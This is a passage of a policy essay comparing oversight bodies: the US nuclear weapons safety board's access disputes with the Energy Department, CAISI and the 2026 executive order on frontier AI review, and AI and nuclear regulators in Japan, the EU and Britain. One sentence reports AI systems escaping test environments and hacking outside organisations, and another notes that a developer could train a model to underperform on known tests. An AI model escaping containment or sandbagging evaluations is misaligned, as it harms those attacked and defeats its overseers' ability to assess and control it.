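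4. If the secretary rejects any part, the board reaffirms or revises its advice. The secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision, and must publish the reasons and send them to six committees of Congress.
5. If the secretary accepts, the department has 90 days to write a plan and normally a year to carry it out.

If the board finds an imminent or severe threat, the president decides and must give Congress the reasons.

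The department accepted the board's recommendations for about thirty years. It first rejected one in September 2019, according to *In Troubling Move, DOE for First Time Rejects Safety Board Recommendation* (2019) by SRS Watch, a group that campaigns about the Savannah River weapons site in South Carolina. The board had recommended stronger protection at the site's plants that handle tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used in warheads. It was concerned that an accident could cause radiation sickness or death in a significant number of people (Federal Register notice, 2020).

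The department replied that it was already dealing with the problem. DNFSB (2019) reaffirmed the recommendation that December and pointed out that officials had not disputed its technical analysis. The board's chairman, Hamilton (2019), voted against reaffirming it in *RFBA by Board Member Roberson to send Recommendation 2019-2 Reaffirmation Letter* and called the recommendation unnecessary. The department published its final refusal in June 2020. Two weeks later the board's staff criticised the steps the department had taken so far, as a report quoted by SRS Watch shows. In 2023 the board asked for yearly progress reports, and in April 2026 the department missed one.

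An agency can also accept advice and then be slow to act on it. In 2026 the department still had not finished work it had promised the board in response to a 2020 recommendation on its nuclear safety rules.

### Who decides what the board may see

The board depends on the department for nearly everything it knows. In May 2018 the department issued an order that restricted what its staff could show the board. The board's Republican and Democratic members unanimously objected, according to the Energy Communities Alliance's *Bipartisan DNFSB calls on DOE, Congress for additional hearings and collaboration* (2018). The following spring, officials at one site twice kept the board's staff out of meetings, Leone reported in *DNFSB Locked Out of Meetings at Nuke Sites After DOE Order* (2019).

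In December 2019 Congress sided with the board and changed its right of "ready access" to "prompt and unfettered access". The department replaced its order in June 2020, and GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020) found that some of the restrictions had no basis in law. The two agencies then signed an agreement on how to work together. Public objections worked, but the process took about two years and required an act of Congress.

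The dispute returned on 10 March 2026, when two senior officials sent the department's field offices a memorandum telling them not to give the board draft rules or internal deliberations, and to refer doubtful requests to headquarters and its lawyers. They argued that the board only advises and has no authority over the safety of the weapons themselves, and that the secretary must keep control of decisions at sites the department owns. Officials do often need to discuss ideas in private, and not every building at these sites handles nuclear material.

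The legal case for withholding information from the board is weak, though. The clause that excludes weapons safety from the board's functions also gives it any weapons information it needs for its work. DNFSB (2026) also told the secretary that the 2019 law forbids the board to publish deliberative information, which would make little sense if the board could not see any. The ban on drafts also limits what the board's advice can achieve, because the board cannot persuade the department not to adopt a safety rule if it can review the rule only once it is in force. The board had asked for the secretary's memorandum on dropping ALARA, the radiation principle that the NRC also wants to abandon, by January 2026, but had not received it by the end of April.

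The board must report denials of access to Congress every six months. DNFSB (2025) reported none in July 2025. DNFSB (2026) reported delays in January but no formal denials. By July, DNFSB (2026) listed eight and called the problems with access the most significant in the board's history. At the Pantex plant in Texas, where workers assemble and dismantle warheads, the board's staff had wanted to review the electrical testers that protect the explosives from stray current. The day after the March memorandum, the department paused its help while it considered whether the review was within the board's powers, and the review did not happen.

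Other denials concerned the Nevada site where the department experiments with nuclear material. Neugeboren (2026), in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*, reported in November that the board had lacked unredacted reports, schedules of highly hazardous activities and operational databases there.

### Empty seats

The board needs three of its five members for a quorum. It has not had all five since 2017, according to GAO. It lacked a quorum from October 2023 to July 2024 and lost it again in January 2025, when its chair retired. By law it may keep making recommendations for up to a year without a quorum. President Trump named nobody in that time, so the power lapsed in January 2026, as The Spokesman-Review had warned it would. The secretary's duty to reply by a deadline applies to formal recommendations, which the board can no longer make.

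Congress had accidentally made this more likely. In 2018, outside reviewers found that board members were quarrelling so badly that the agency could hardly function, and one chairman had proposed abolishing it. Congress responded by barring members from staying on after their terms except to preserve a quorum. The board had already lost its quorum when Thomas Summers's term ended in October 2025, so he had to leave. Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025) reported that his departure left one member, Patricia Lee, whose term runs until October 2027.

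Energy officials had told GAO that vacancies did not affect their daily dealings with the board. By April 2026, some were citing its lack of a quorum as the reason for not answering the board. The board replied that the duty to cooperate does not depend on a quorum, but a single member carries less weight than five experts from both parties. The weapons plants can also keep operating without a board, whereas vacancies at the NRC would delay new reactors.

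In August 2026 the department revised 46 of the directives that govern its laboratories and weapons plants and cancelled four more. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published another letter, in which senators asked the department's inspector general to investigate because they feared the changes had removed formal ways of settling disputes and standard reporting of injuries. The department says it is moving from checking procedures to judging results. *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (Arms Control Association, 2026) describes the changes as an attempt to weaken oversight while the department tries to produce more warheads. The association campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons.

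The board's inspectors used to post weekly reports from five of the sites. In July, according to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*, the board stopped posting these and other technical reports while it reviewed sensitive information with the department. Some of the material may need protection because it concerns nuclear weapons. But people who live near the plants now know less about them, much as AI users lost CAISI's model reviews in June, and the department under inspection has a say in when the reports return. The board's next list of denials is due in Congress in January 2027.

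## Who decides on frontier AI models in the United States

A statute obliges the energy secretary to answer the safety board at the weapons sites, but Transformer points out that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. Its influence therefore depends on how much senior officials want to hear from it. In 2026 those officials began deciding whether companies could release particular models, and CAISI had only a small part in the decisions.

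### From safety institute to innovation center

President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety on 30 October 2023, and within days his administration announced an AI Safety Institute inside NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. The institute could not block a model's release and relied on voluntary agreements, starting with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, which gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests.

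President Trump cancelled Biden's order on the day he returned to office in January 2025 but kept the institute. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI and said that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", although the institute's standards were voluntary. He also said the center would "evaluate and enhance" American innovation, which gave it both a safety mission and a promotion mission.

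Two people familiar with CAISI told Transformer that it kept testing frontier models after the name change, as the institute had before. Gold puts CAISI's staff at roughly 30 in *‘It feels like early COVID’*, a CNN report.

### April and May 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced its Mythos model and said it was too dangerous to release publicly because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos had found more than 10,000 previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. Officials who had paid little attention to AI testing now wanted a say in who did it.

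Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, became director of CAISI that month and lost the job four days later. Transformer reports that the White House removed him, in part because of its antipathy towards Anthropic. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, gives a milder account, in which the Commerce Department chose somebody else while Burns was still joining. The job went to Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Excluding people who have worked for frontier AI companies would leave CAISI short of experts, because few others understand the models, though officials could reasonably worry about a tester judging a former employer's models.

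On 5 May CAISI announced agreements to test unreleased models from Google, Microsoft and xAI. Its agreements, which also included OpenAI and Anthropic, then covered most of the leading American developers. A few days later the announcement disappeared from CAISI's website. Gold's sources said the White House had asked CAISI to delete it because it would conflict with an executive order Trump planned to sign. CAISI was also told to stop communicating with the public and to stay out of interagency meetings.

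Trump was due to sign that order on 21 May but cancelled the ceremony at the last minute, saying the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology". The Next Web reports that a draft obtained by Axios would have set up safety evaluations before release, required developers of the most powerful systems to report to the government, and given CAISI a formal mandate. The White House had apparently silenced CAISI to make way for an order that would have strengthened it, and then dropped the order.

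### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

Trump signed a weaker order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. Its preamble rejects "overly burdensome regulation" and then discusses new risks to national security. Section 3 covers the review of models.

- Three departments lead: the Treasury, the War Department acting through the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects classified networks, and Homeland Security acting through its cyber defence agency, CISA. They must consult three others: the White House chief of staff, acting through the national cyber director; the president's science adviser; and the Commerce secretary, acting through NIST.
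- Under section 3(a), they develop a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models qualify, after consulting the national cyber director, the science adviser, CISA's director and, where appropriate, other War Department officials.
- Under section 3(b), they design a voluntary framework with the developers. A company can ask whether a model under development is covered. It can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners", such as firms that run critical infrastructure, and it can work with the government to choose those partners.
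- Section 3(c) rules out reading any of this as authority for compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits.

Section 5 of the order contains the standard clauses that end most executive orders. Under these clauses, the order does not change the powers that statutes give to departments, it depends on money Congress has already provided, and nobody can enforce it in court.

Commerce has a say in how the scheme works, but the NSA director does not have to consult it about a particular model. CAISI sits inside NIST, two levels below Commerce, although the NSA's AI Security Center works with it on evaluations, according to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*. Horizon, which places technical specialists in government jobs, attributes the Treasury's leading role to Mythos, which the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, saw as a threat to the banks. Until then the department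 had done little on AI policy. CISA, the third lead agency, has lost about a third of its staff in a year and is on its third acting director. Of the three, only the NSA has the technical staff to judge a model.

Suppose a company plans to give a new model to a group of banks on 1 March. It asks the NSA whether the model is covered, learns that it is, and hands it over for testing on 30 January. On 25 February the testers find that the model can break into the control systems of power stations. The order does not set out a next step. The testers can tell the company, and officials can ask it to wait, but under section 3 alone the company can go ahead on 1 March.

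The threshold concerns only hacking ability. A model would not be covered just because it could help someone make a biological weapon or had deceived its testers, although CAISI's tasks include testing for biological and chemical risks. The Congressional Research Service sees federal policy continuing to shift from AI safety, such as giving systems human values, to AI security, such as protecting against cyberattacks. It also says the scheme could miss a dangerous model if developers decline to take part, officials draw the criteria too narrowly, or 30 days is too short.

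Models can also be dangerous before release. In July OpenAI disclosed that one of its systems had escaped a test environment and hacked into another organisation, and Anthropic and Meta then reported similar incidents. These happened during testing, so a review that begins a month before release could easily come too late for them.

### Two interventions in June

Section 3(c) prevents the government from using the order to create a licence, but section 5 leaves the Commerce Department's export powers unchanged. Commerce used those powers ten days later, on 12 June, when it told Anthropic in a private letter to deny foreigners access to Mythos and its public version, Fable.

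According to Politico, as relayed by Transformer, the officials who weighed in on the government's response to Mythos were Lutnick, Bessent, national cyber director Sean Cairncross, export control chief Jeffrey Kessler and three White House aides. Fall had received a briefing on the model's abilities, his office seems to have tested it a few days before the ban, and he later held technical meetings with Anthropic and other officials. But it was Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, who pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

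Commerce lifted the restriction by the end of June, after Lutnick said he was satisfied with Anthropic's safety plans, according to a Ukrainian news article, Сизов (2026), *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку*. Mitchell quotes Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the matter, as saying that CAISI's researchers had tested both its earlier safeguards and its new ones and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's account is accurate, it is hard to reconcile with Kessler's statement to Congress that the restriction rested on the government's own evaluation. Perhaps another agency did that evaluation, or perhaps the safeguards were strong in general but had one serious gap. A published assessment might have settled the question, but that same month the administration stopped CAISI from publishing any.

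On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, gives these dates in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

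Officials held back the public release of GPT-5.6 for twelve days, well short of 30, but at a stage the order does not mention. Under section 3(b), the government's early access ends when trusted partners get the model, and the partners already had GPT-5.6. The voluntary framework did not exist yet, since the departments had until 1 August to write it.

### The framework nobody has published

Fall resigned on 20 July after about three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, also became acting head of CAISI, which still had no permanent head in November. Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws that section 2 of the order had called for, was also introduced in July. According to the Ukrainian article, which cites CNBC, Commerce was among the participants, but the government did not name CAISI as one.

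On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The framework is unclassified but has not been published, and the benchmarks and thresholds are classified.

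There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. A developer who knew the exact tests could train a model to do badly on them, and an attacker would learn which abilities worry the government most. These reasons don't apply to the scheme's rules, such as who decides, how long they have and what a company can do if it disagrees. The companies have at least seen a draft, as the nuclear industry did with the AEC's accident study.

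The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that outsiders did not know which models it covers, who has access to it, or whether participating companies may still share models with foreign governments. The last question matters to the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests American models.

### Since September

On 29 September Trump hosted the heads of the leading AI companies and signed an accord with them. The other signers included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. As its main steps, each company will set up strong internal controls, bring in an independent external auditor to check them, and have a board committee evaluate the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed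 accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

Outside auditors would be an improvement for companies that have had none. But those steps do not include sending the reports to the government or the public, and an auditor who finds a serious danger may be able to tell only the client. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and expected to name about ten people to oversee it. By early November the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies, according to ABC News.

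The same day, Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). CAISI's latest name follows from that order.

In early October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). It has four members (ANI, *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*, 2026), including Bessent and Vice President Vance (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). The choice of Clayton may be significant because in the spring Cairncross's office proposed a large AI evaluation center inside the office Clayton now runs. Nobody has announced such a center, though, and Clayton's stated task is to coordinate federal efforts to keep the United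 States ahead in AI, which is a promotion mission.

About a week later, a plan emerged for three senior CAISI officials to report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with Commerce. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage CAISI. If so, White House officials were helping to run CAISI at about the time it lost its director and deleted its announcement, and those events look more like decisions by some of its own managers than attacks from outside.

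The move has practical advantages. CAISI's findings seem to have had little effect in June, and testers who report directly to presidential advisers are harder to leave out of the next decision. But Cairncross's office drafted much of the June order, which gave CAISI almost no role, and the office proposed having the intelligence agencies do the evaluations instead.

The White House has also commissioned a report on AI risks from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. David Sacks co-chairs the council. He was Trump's AI adviser until March and reportedly intervened to delay the May order. Its members include Huang and the investor Marc Andreessen, who know the industry well and have a great deal of money invested in it.

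### Who holds the controls

The government can intervene in a model's release either through the voluntary review under the June order or through export controls, which it used with Anthropic.

| Control | Voluntary review | Export restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Who can say no? | Nobody; officials can only ask a company to wait | The Commerce Department |
| Who can overrule that no? | The company, by releasing the model anyway | The Commerce secretary or the president |
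| Who appoints and removes? | The president chooses the NSA director with the Senate's consent; the Commerce Department chooses CAISI's head, subject to the White House | The president chooses the Commerce officials in charge, with the Senate's consent |
| Who sets the budget? | Congress, which has provided nothing extra for the order's tasks | Congress |
| Who may publish? | The White House in practice | The Commerce Department, which writes to companies privately |

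The people who test models have no power to restrict them and no right to be consulted by those who do. A company can refuse a request under the voluntary review, but it doesn't know whether the Commerce Department will then send it a letter.

Of the five controls, control over appointments has probably done the most damage to CAISI, which had three heads in four months, counting Raman. A director who has seen a predecessor leave after four days has little reason to press an unwelcome finding. Control over publication comes second, because publishing was CAISI's main way of influencing people who have no duty to listen to it. More money would help, but it would not fix either problem.

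The courts provide little check on the government's decisions about frontier models. Unlike the environmentalists who sued the AEC over Calvert Cliffs, nobody has a law to rely on if the government ignores a CAISI report or spends more than 30 days on a model. Anthropic might have challenged the export restriction in court, but the restriction ended within three weeks.

### The argument over who should test

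Commerce officials argue that testing works only if companies cooperate. The Next Web reports their view that putting evaluation in an intelligence agency would scare off developers and lead other countries to see American safety testing as a weapon. CAISI's record gives their argument some support, since by May it had agreements with five leading companies despite having no power to compel them. OpenAI has also publicly argued for keeping evaluation in a civilian agency. Some officials told Gold that the NSA's rules for handling sensitive information would get in the way and that only CAISI has the right staff.

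A tester that depends on companies' goodwill has to be careful not to lose it. A company can leave a voluntary agreement after a harsh report, and its competitors will notice. Cooperation has also become a poor measure of trust since June, because a company may now hand over its model out of fear of export controls.

Security officials reply that professionals who break into computers should handle models that can do the same. The NSA has some of the government's best cyber specialists, and it can compare a model's discoveries with secret knowledge of what foreign hackers can do, which no civilian office could easily do. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Gold that only the government can properly measure some risks, such as whether a model knows classified information and might leak it. But Adler thinks CAISI is essential for this work, so his point supports government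 testing more than it supports the NSA.

The NSA's weakness as a reviewer is that it wants to use the abilities it would be judging. Its director also commands US Cyber Command, which carries out military operations in cyberspace. To the NSA, a model that finds thousands of unknown software flaws is both a danger and an excellent tool. Its testers might measure the danger accurately but still prefer to keep the findings, and some of the flaws, secret. Its expertise also doesn't cover every risk. Horizon notes that if the next alarm concerns biology, other agencies will have the relevant knowledge.

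The government is also a customer. On 5 June Trump signed a memorandum telling national security agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff. Earlier in the year, as Gold recounts, the Defense Department, which contains the NSA, had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company would not let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Courts have since disagreed about the designation. The department that decides which models the government should review is therefore in a lawsuit with a company that builds them.

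The aides who favour industry, including Sacks, are concerned first with the race with China. They think rules would slow American companies while Chinese ones carried on, and that any system written now would soon be out of date. The first concern is serious if the American lead is only a matter of months. But a standard one-month review would reduce that lead less than it seems to. If developers keep working on the next model while officials test the last one, every release comes a month late, and the lead shrinks by one month in total, however many models they release. Companies could avoid even that delay by handing over a model while they finish their own checks.

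The second point is harder to answer, because Mythos changed the government's priorities within weeks, and a statute from 2025 would probably not have anticipated it. But companies still faced interference in 2026 without such rules. Anthropic had to switch off two products worldwide, and OpenAI had to change a launch at short notice. OpenAI told officials that this approach was not sustainable. It has also asked for more money and support for CAISI, so the aides who oppose regulation on behalf of industry want less regulation than some of the industry does.

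The Center for American Progress argues that the government now licenses frontier models without admitting it, and objects to this more than to any one agency. It says officials set the standards, help choose who gets early access and tell companies when they may launch, without a statute, published criteria or a means of appeal. As evidence, it notes that Commerce restricted Anthropic's models on 12 June and that two weeks later OpenAI agreed to a request it had no legal duty to obey.

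A company might agree to a twelve-day wait because refusing could keep its model off the market for longer. If it refuses and Commerce responds with a restriction, nobody can tell it how long that will last. As a rough example, suppose the company expects a restriction to last 60 days and loses the same amount each day. Refusing then makes sense only if the chance of a restriction is below 20%, because a 20% chance of losing 60 days is an expected loss of 12. Officials don't need to threaten anyone to create this pressure, and they may not even intend it.

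The center worries most about favouritism. Under secret rules, a president could give one political party early access to a powerful model, or hold back a company he disliked while its rival launched. The center does not claim that this has happened, and it concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It wants a temporary power to restrict a model, with public disclosure and court review. Bills before Congress would create something similar.

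"Licensing" may still be too strong a word. A licensing system stops every product until someone approves it, but the public evidence covers only one restriction and one request, both over by mid-July. Companies have launched many models since then. Officials may have reviewed all or some of them, or asked for changes that nobody has reported, and the framework that would help outsiders find out has not been published.

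## Ministries and international bodies that do both

The US Commerce Department promotes a technology that it also tests, and other public bodies have had similar dual roles. Until 2012, Japan kept its nuclear safety regulator inside the industry ministry. The European Union and Britain house their AI testers with officials who promote AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has promoted and inspected nuclear technology since 1957.

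### Japan before Fukushima

Starting in 2001, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) regulated Japan's reactors from inside the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. Officials rotated through the ministry's offices, so a NISA inspector's next job might be to promote nuclear power. A separate Nuclear Safety Commission, outside the ministry, checked NISA's work but could only advise.

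After the Fukushima meltdowns of March 2011, Japan's parliament appointed the first independent inquiry in its history. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012) drew on interviews with 1,167 people. It found that the regulator, NISA, and the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had known since 2006 that a large enough tsunami could cut off all electricity at the site, on which the cooling systems depended heavily. NISA also knew that TEPCO had prepared nothing, but gave it no specific instructions. When new guidelines called for stronger protection against earthquakes, NISA left the work to the operators, and TEPCO had done none of it on the three reactors that melted down.

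Regulators also asked companies what they wanted before making rules. In one case they told operators that they need not plan for a total power failure because it was unlikely, then asked them to write the justification. The companies were supplying the regulator's estimate of *p* in the earlier formula. The inquiry had to use its legal powers to get evidence of this after NISA failed to respond to several requests.

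The inquiry called the regulators' independence from politicians, promoters and operators "a mockery". But the Nuclear Safety Commission, which had no promotion mission, went along with TEPCO too. The inquiry put much of the blame on a lack of expertise, which left the regulators reliant on the companies they supervised. Its chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, blamed habits of obedience and group loyalty, and thought other Japanese people in the same jobs might well have done the same. If he was right, moving NISA to another ministry would have changed little. The inquiry also warned that renaming institutions would not solve the problem. *Lessons From Fukushima* compared this inquiry with three others into the accident and found that the four mostly agreed that regulatory oversight had been weak.

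### The regulator of 2012

In September 2012 Japan replaced both bodies with the Nuclear Regulation Authority. The prime minister appoints its five members for five-year terms with the consent of both houses of parliament, and can dismiss them only on limited grounds. The authority belongs administratively to the Environment Ministry, but the minister does not direct its decisions.

The law also contains a "no-return rule", which forbids the authority's staff to transfer to offices that promote nuclear power, though it allowed exceptions for the first five years. An inspector who cannot go back to the promoters has less reason to please them. But the rule does not cover every job in the industry ministry, and it does not stop officials from leaving promotional offices to join the authority. By 2022 former officials of that ministry held the top three staff posts at the authority.

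That year the government was preparing to let reactors run for more than 60 years. Staff from the authority met privately with the industry ministry's energy officials about the change before the commissioners had considered it, and a citizens' group exposed the meetings in December. In February 2023 the commissioners approved new inspection rules for old reactors by four votes to one. The geologist Akira Ishiwatari dissented, objecting that no new scientific finding justified the change. Parliament then moved the limit on reactors' lifetimes from the law that the authority enforces to one that the industry ministry enforces. The authority can still refuse to let an old reactor run if it fails inspection, but the ministry that promotes nuclear power now controls the general limit on how long reactors may run.

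The authority has been strict in other ways. In November 2024 it rejected a reactor for the first time, because it could not rule out an active fault underneath. By the end of that year, 14 of the 54 reactors Japan had before the accident had restarted. Keeping reactors shut has also done harm. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that the shutdown raised electricity prices enough to cause at least 1,280 extra deaths in cold weather between 2011 and 2014, as people heated their homes less. The authority was responsible for only part of the shutdown. It did not exist for the first eighteen months, and courts, local governors and incomplete applications also delayed restarts.

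A regulator can be independent and strict and still check the wrong things. The Asia Pacific Initiative's *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2022), a think tank's follow-up inquiry, describes "homework style" regulation, in which the regulator sets tasks and treats any operator who completes them as safe. The alternative is to set a goal, such as protecting residents in an accident, and leave operators to work out how to meet it. Set tasks are easier to check but offer little protection against dangers the regulator has not thought of.

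### The European AI Office

The EU's AI Act of 2024 put the European Commission, the EU's executive, in charge of supervising general-purpose AI models. The Commission does this through the AI Office, part of its digital policy department, which also funds AI research and tries to get European businesses to use more AI. The office itself has both roles. Its new lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, will work on "innovation and adoption" as well as model testing, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

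The office has much stronger legal powers than CAISI. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for testing and order companies to reduce risks, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. It can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act also lets it require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

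Under the Act, companies can release a model without permission, but they must tell the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, and must assess and reduce its risks. The Commission can investigate before or after release, and a company can challenge its decisions at the EU's Court of Justice. European officials therefore have the power to say no, which American testers lack, and companies have the criteria and the appeal that the Center for American Progress found missing in the United States.

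Three other groups take part.

- The AI Board has one representative from each member state. It advises the Commission, which must consult it before evaluating a model. It cannot veto a decision, and the AI Office attends without a vote but provides its secretariat.
- The Scientific Panel consists of 60 independent experts, chosen by the Commission. It can issue a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission may then use its powers, but the Act does not oblige it to.
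- National authorities enforce the rules for most other AI systems. The Act requires them to act independently, impartially and without bias, and tells governments to give them enough money and staff.

The Act does not require the same independence of the AI Office. EU treaties make the commissioners independent of national governments, but the commissioners also promote European AI. The officials who check an employer's recruitment software therefore have a clearer legal guarantee of independence than those who check frontier models. Even the clearer guarantee covers only how an authority uses its powers, so a government could probably still place the authority under its economics ministry.

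The panel's alerts resemble the recommendations of the American safety boards but carry a weaker duty to respond. If a model later did harm, an alert could at least make inaction harder to defend, provided that people found out about the alert.

Critics have concentrated on money and staff. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the think tank Pour Demain judged the office's projected budget and staffing inadequate for enforcement, and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The European Commission emphasises that the office had begun working with developers before August. For a year, it had received information from them and held technical talks to improve how they handled risk, and most of the relevant companies had signed a code of practice. Those talks may well have done more than an early fine would have. They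 also resemble CAISI's voluntary agreements, except that European officials can now order a company to act if talks fail.

The Commission has been willing to pursue large companies. In January 2026 it opened an investigation under a different law into the social network X over sexually explicit images made with the Grok chatbot. Because X is American, the case created little conflict between the Commission's two missions. A dangerous model from Mistral, the leading French developer, would be a better test. American companies bring a different pressure, because the commissioners also negotiate trade with the United States, where CAISI's tasks include opposing burdensome foreign regulation.

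The Commission has also been willing to ease its own rules. In November 2025 it proposed postponing the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. The new dates are December 2027, and August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The technical standards were not ready, so companies would have had to comply without knowing exactly how. That is a reasonable ground for delay, and the delay did not affect the powers over general-purpose models. But the standards had been late for some time, and the Commission could have issued temporary guidance instead.

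### The UK's AI Security Institute

Britain set up its institute in November 2023 without regulatory power. For most of the time since then, the institute sat in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which was also supposed to help the AI industry grow. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up that department. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* lists the institute, AI strategy and the use of AI in public services among the functions that moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister.

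The move brought the institute closer to the prime minister but kept it alongside bodies that promote AI. A new AI Taskforce beside it is meant to unlock AI's opportunities for growth. According to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition*, the Cabinet Office also shares control of the £500 million Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British AI firms. The Institute for Government, a think tank, found it hard to see the reason for dismantling a department whose focus and expertise had been an improvement.

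The institute is nevertheless in a much better position than CAISI. Transformer puts the institute's funding at close to $90 million a year, almost six times CAISI's. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in a speech that it had over a hundred technical experts (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). Its findings also reach people who can use them, because it works with the National Cyber Security Centre and contributes to regulators' work.

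Money is probably the main reason for the difference, since a tester that finds serious flaws gets invited back. Personal connections also helped. Until September 2026 the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's adviser on AI. When Leung moved to part-time roles, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) quoted Narayan praising her for building the institute and for establishing AI Growth Zones, areas meant to attract data centres. Her two jobs gave the testers a direct route to the prime minister, but a warning she delivered might have slowed down her own work.

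The British institute has also had steadier political support. Three prime ministers from two parties have backed it, while CAISI's leadership kept changing. British ministers also have less to lose from a harsh finding, because the companies whose frontier models the institute tests are mostly American. Even Google DeepMind, which is based in London, has an American owner. If a release were delayed, Britain would get some of the safety benefit and bear little of the commercial loss. This may explain why a department that promotes AI has tolerated the institute so well, and it suggests that the British arrangement would not work as smoothly in a country with several frontier developers.

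The same fact makes the institute vulnerable. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it cannot compel a company to hand over a model. In September the White House reportedly asked American developers to keep new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute got its access back after 17 days. If the companies had launched the models in that time, British testers would have seen them no earlier than everyone else. None of the five controls, as applied to British ministers, would have revealed this weakness, because the people who could cut off the institute's access worked for another government.

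Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to rely less on early access. One of their proposals is for it to help build a British industry of firms that test and certify AI, which the government thinks could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. They acknowledge that this would take a political decision to widen its remit. The institute would then have a mission to promote the firms that inspect AI developers, which is less dangerous than promoting the developers themselves, since demand for inspectors rises when people take risks seriously. But the institute might hesitate to report that a firm it had helped to establish was doing poor work.

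### British plans in autumn 2026

In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (12 October 2026), the government said it would consider using its cyber security bill to have serious AI incidents and near misses identified and reported. Collecting reports of near misses could help officials see the kind of patterns the NRC missed before Three Mile Island. The institute and the National Cyber Security Centre are also working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which can act with little supervision. Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary", but these plans did not include a power to demand access to models.

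Later that month the government announced growth and safety measures in a single package. HM Treasury promised in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) to help home-grown AI firms expand and to keep the country safe. Ingham's *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget* (2026) lists £120 million for the institute and £60 million more for the Sovereign AI Fund. A minister who has to announce both together may find it harder to cut either, but the two will also compete when money is short, as revenue collection and drilling safety did at the Minerals Management Service.

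On 29 November the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Prime Minister Burnham about the growing risks of AI. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes the institute's judgement that existing safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham had the letter published the next day and read part of it to a committee of MPs. In Washington, officials had stopped CAISI's reports five months earlier. But the prime minister chose to publish the letter and wanted publicity for the subject, so a letter that embarrassed the government would be a harder test of the institute's independence.

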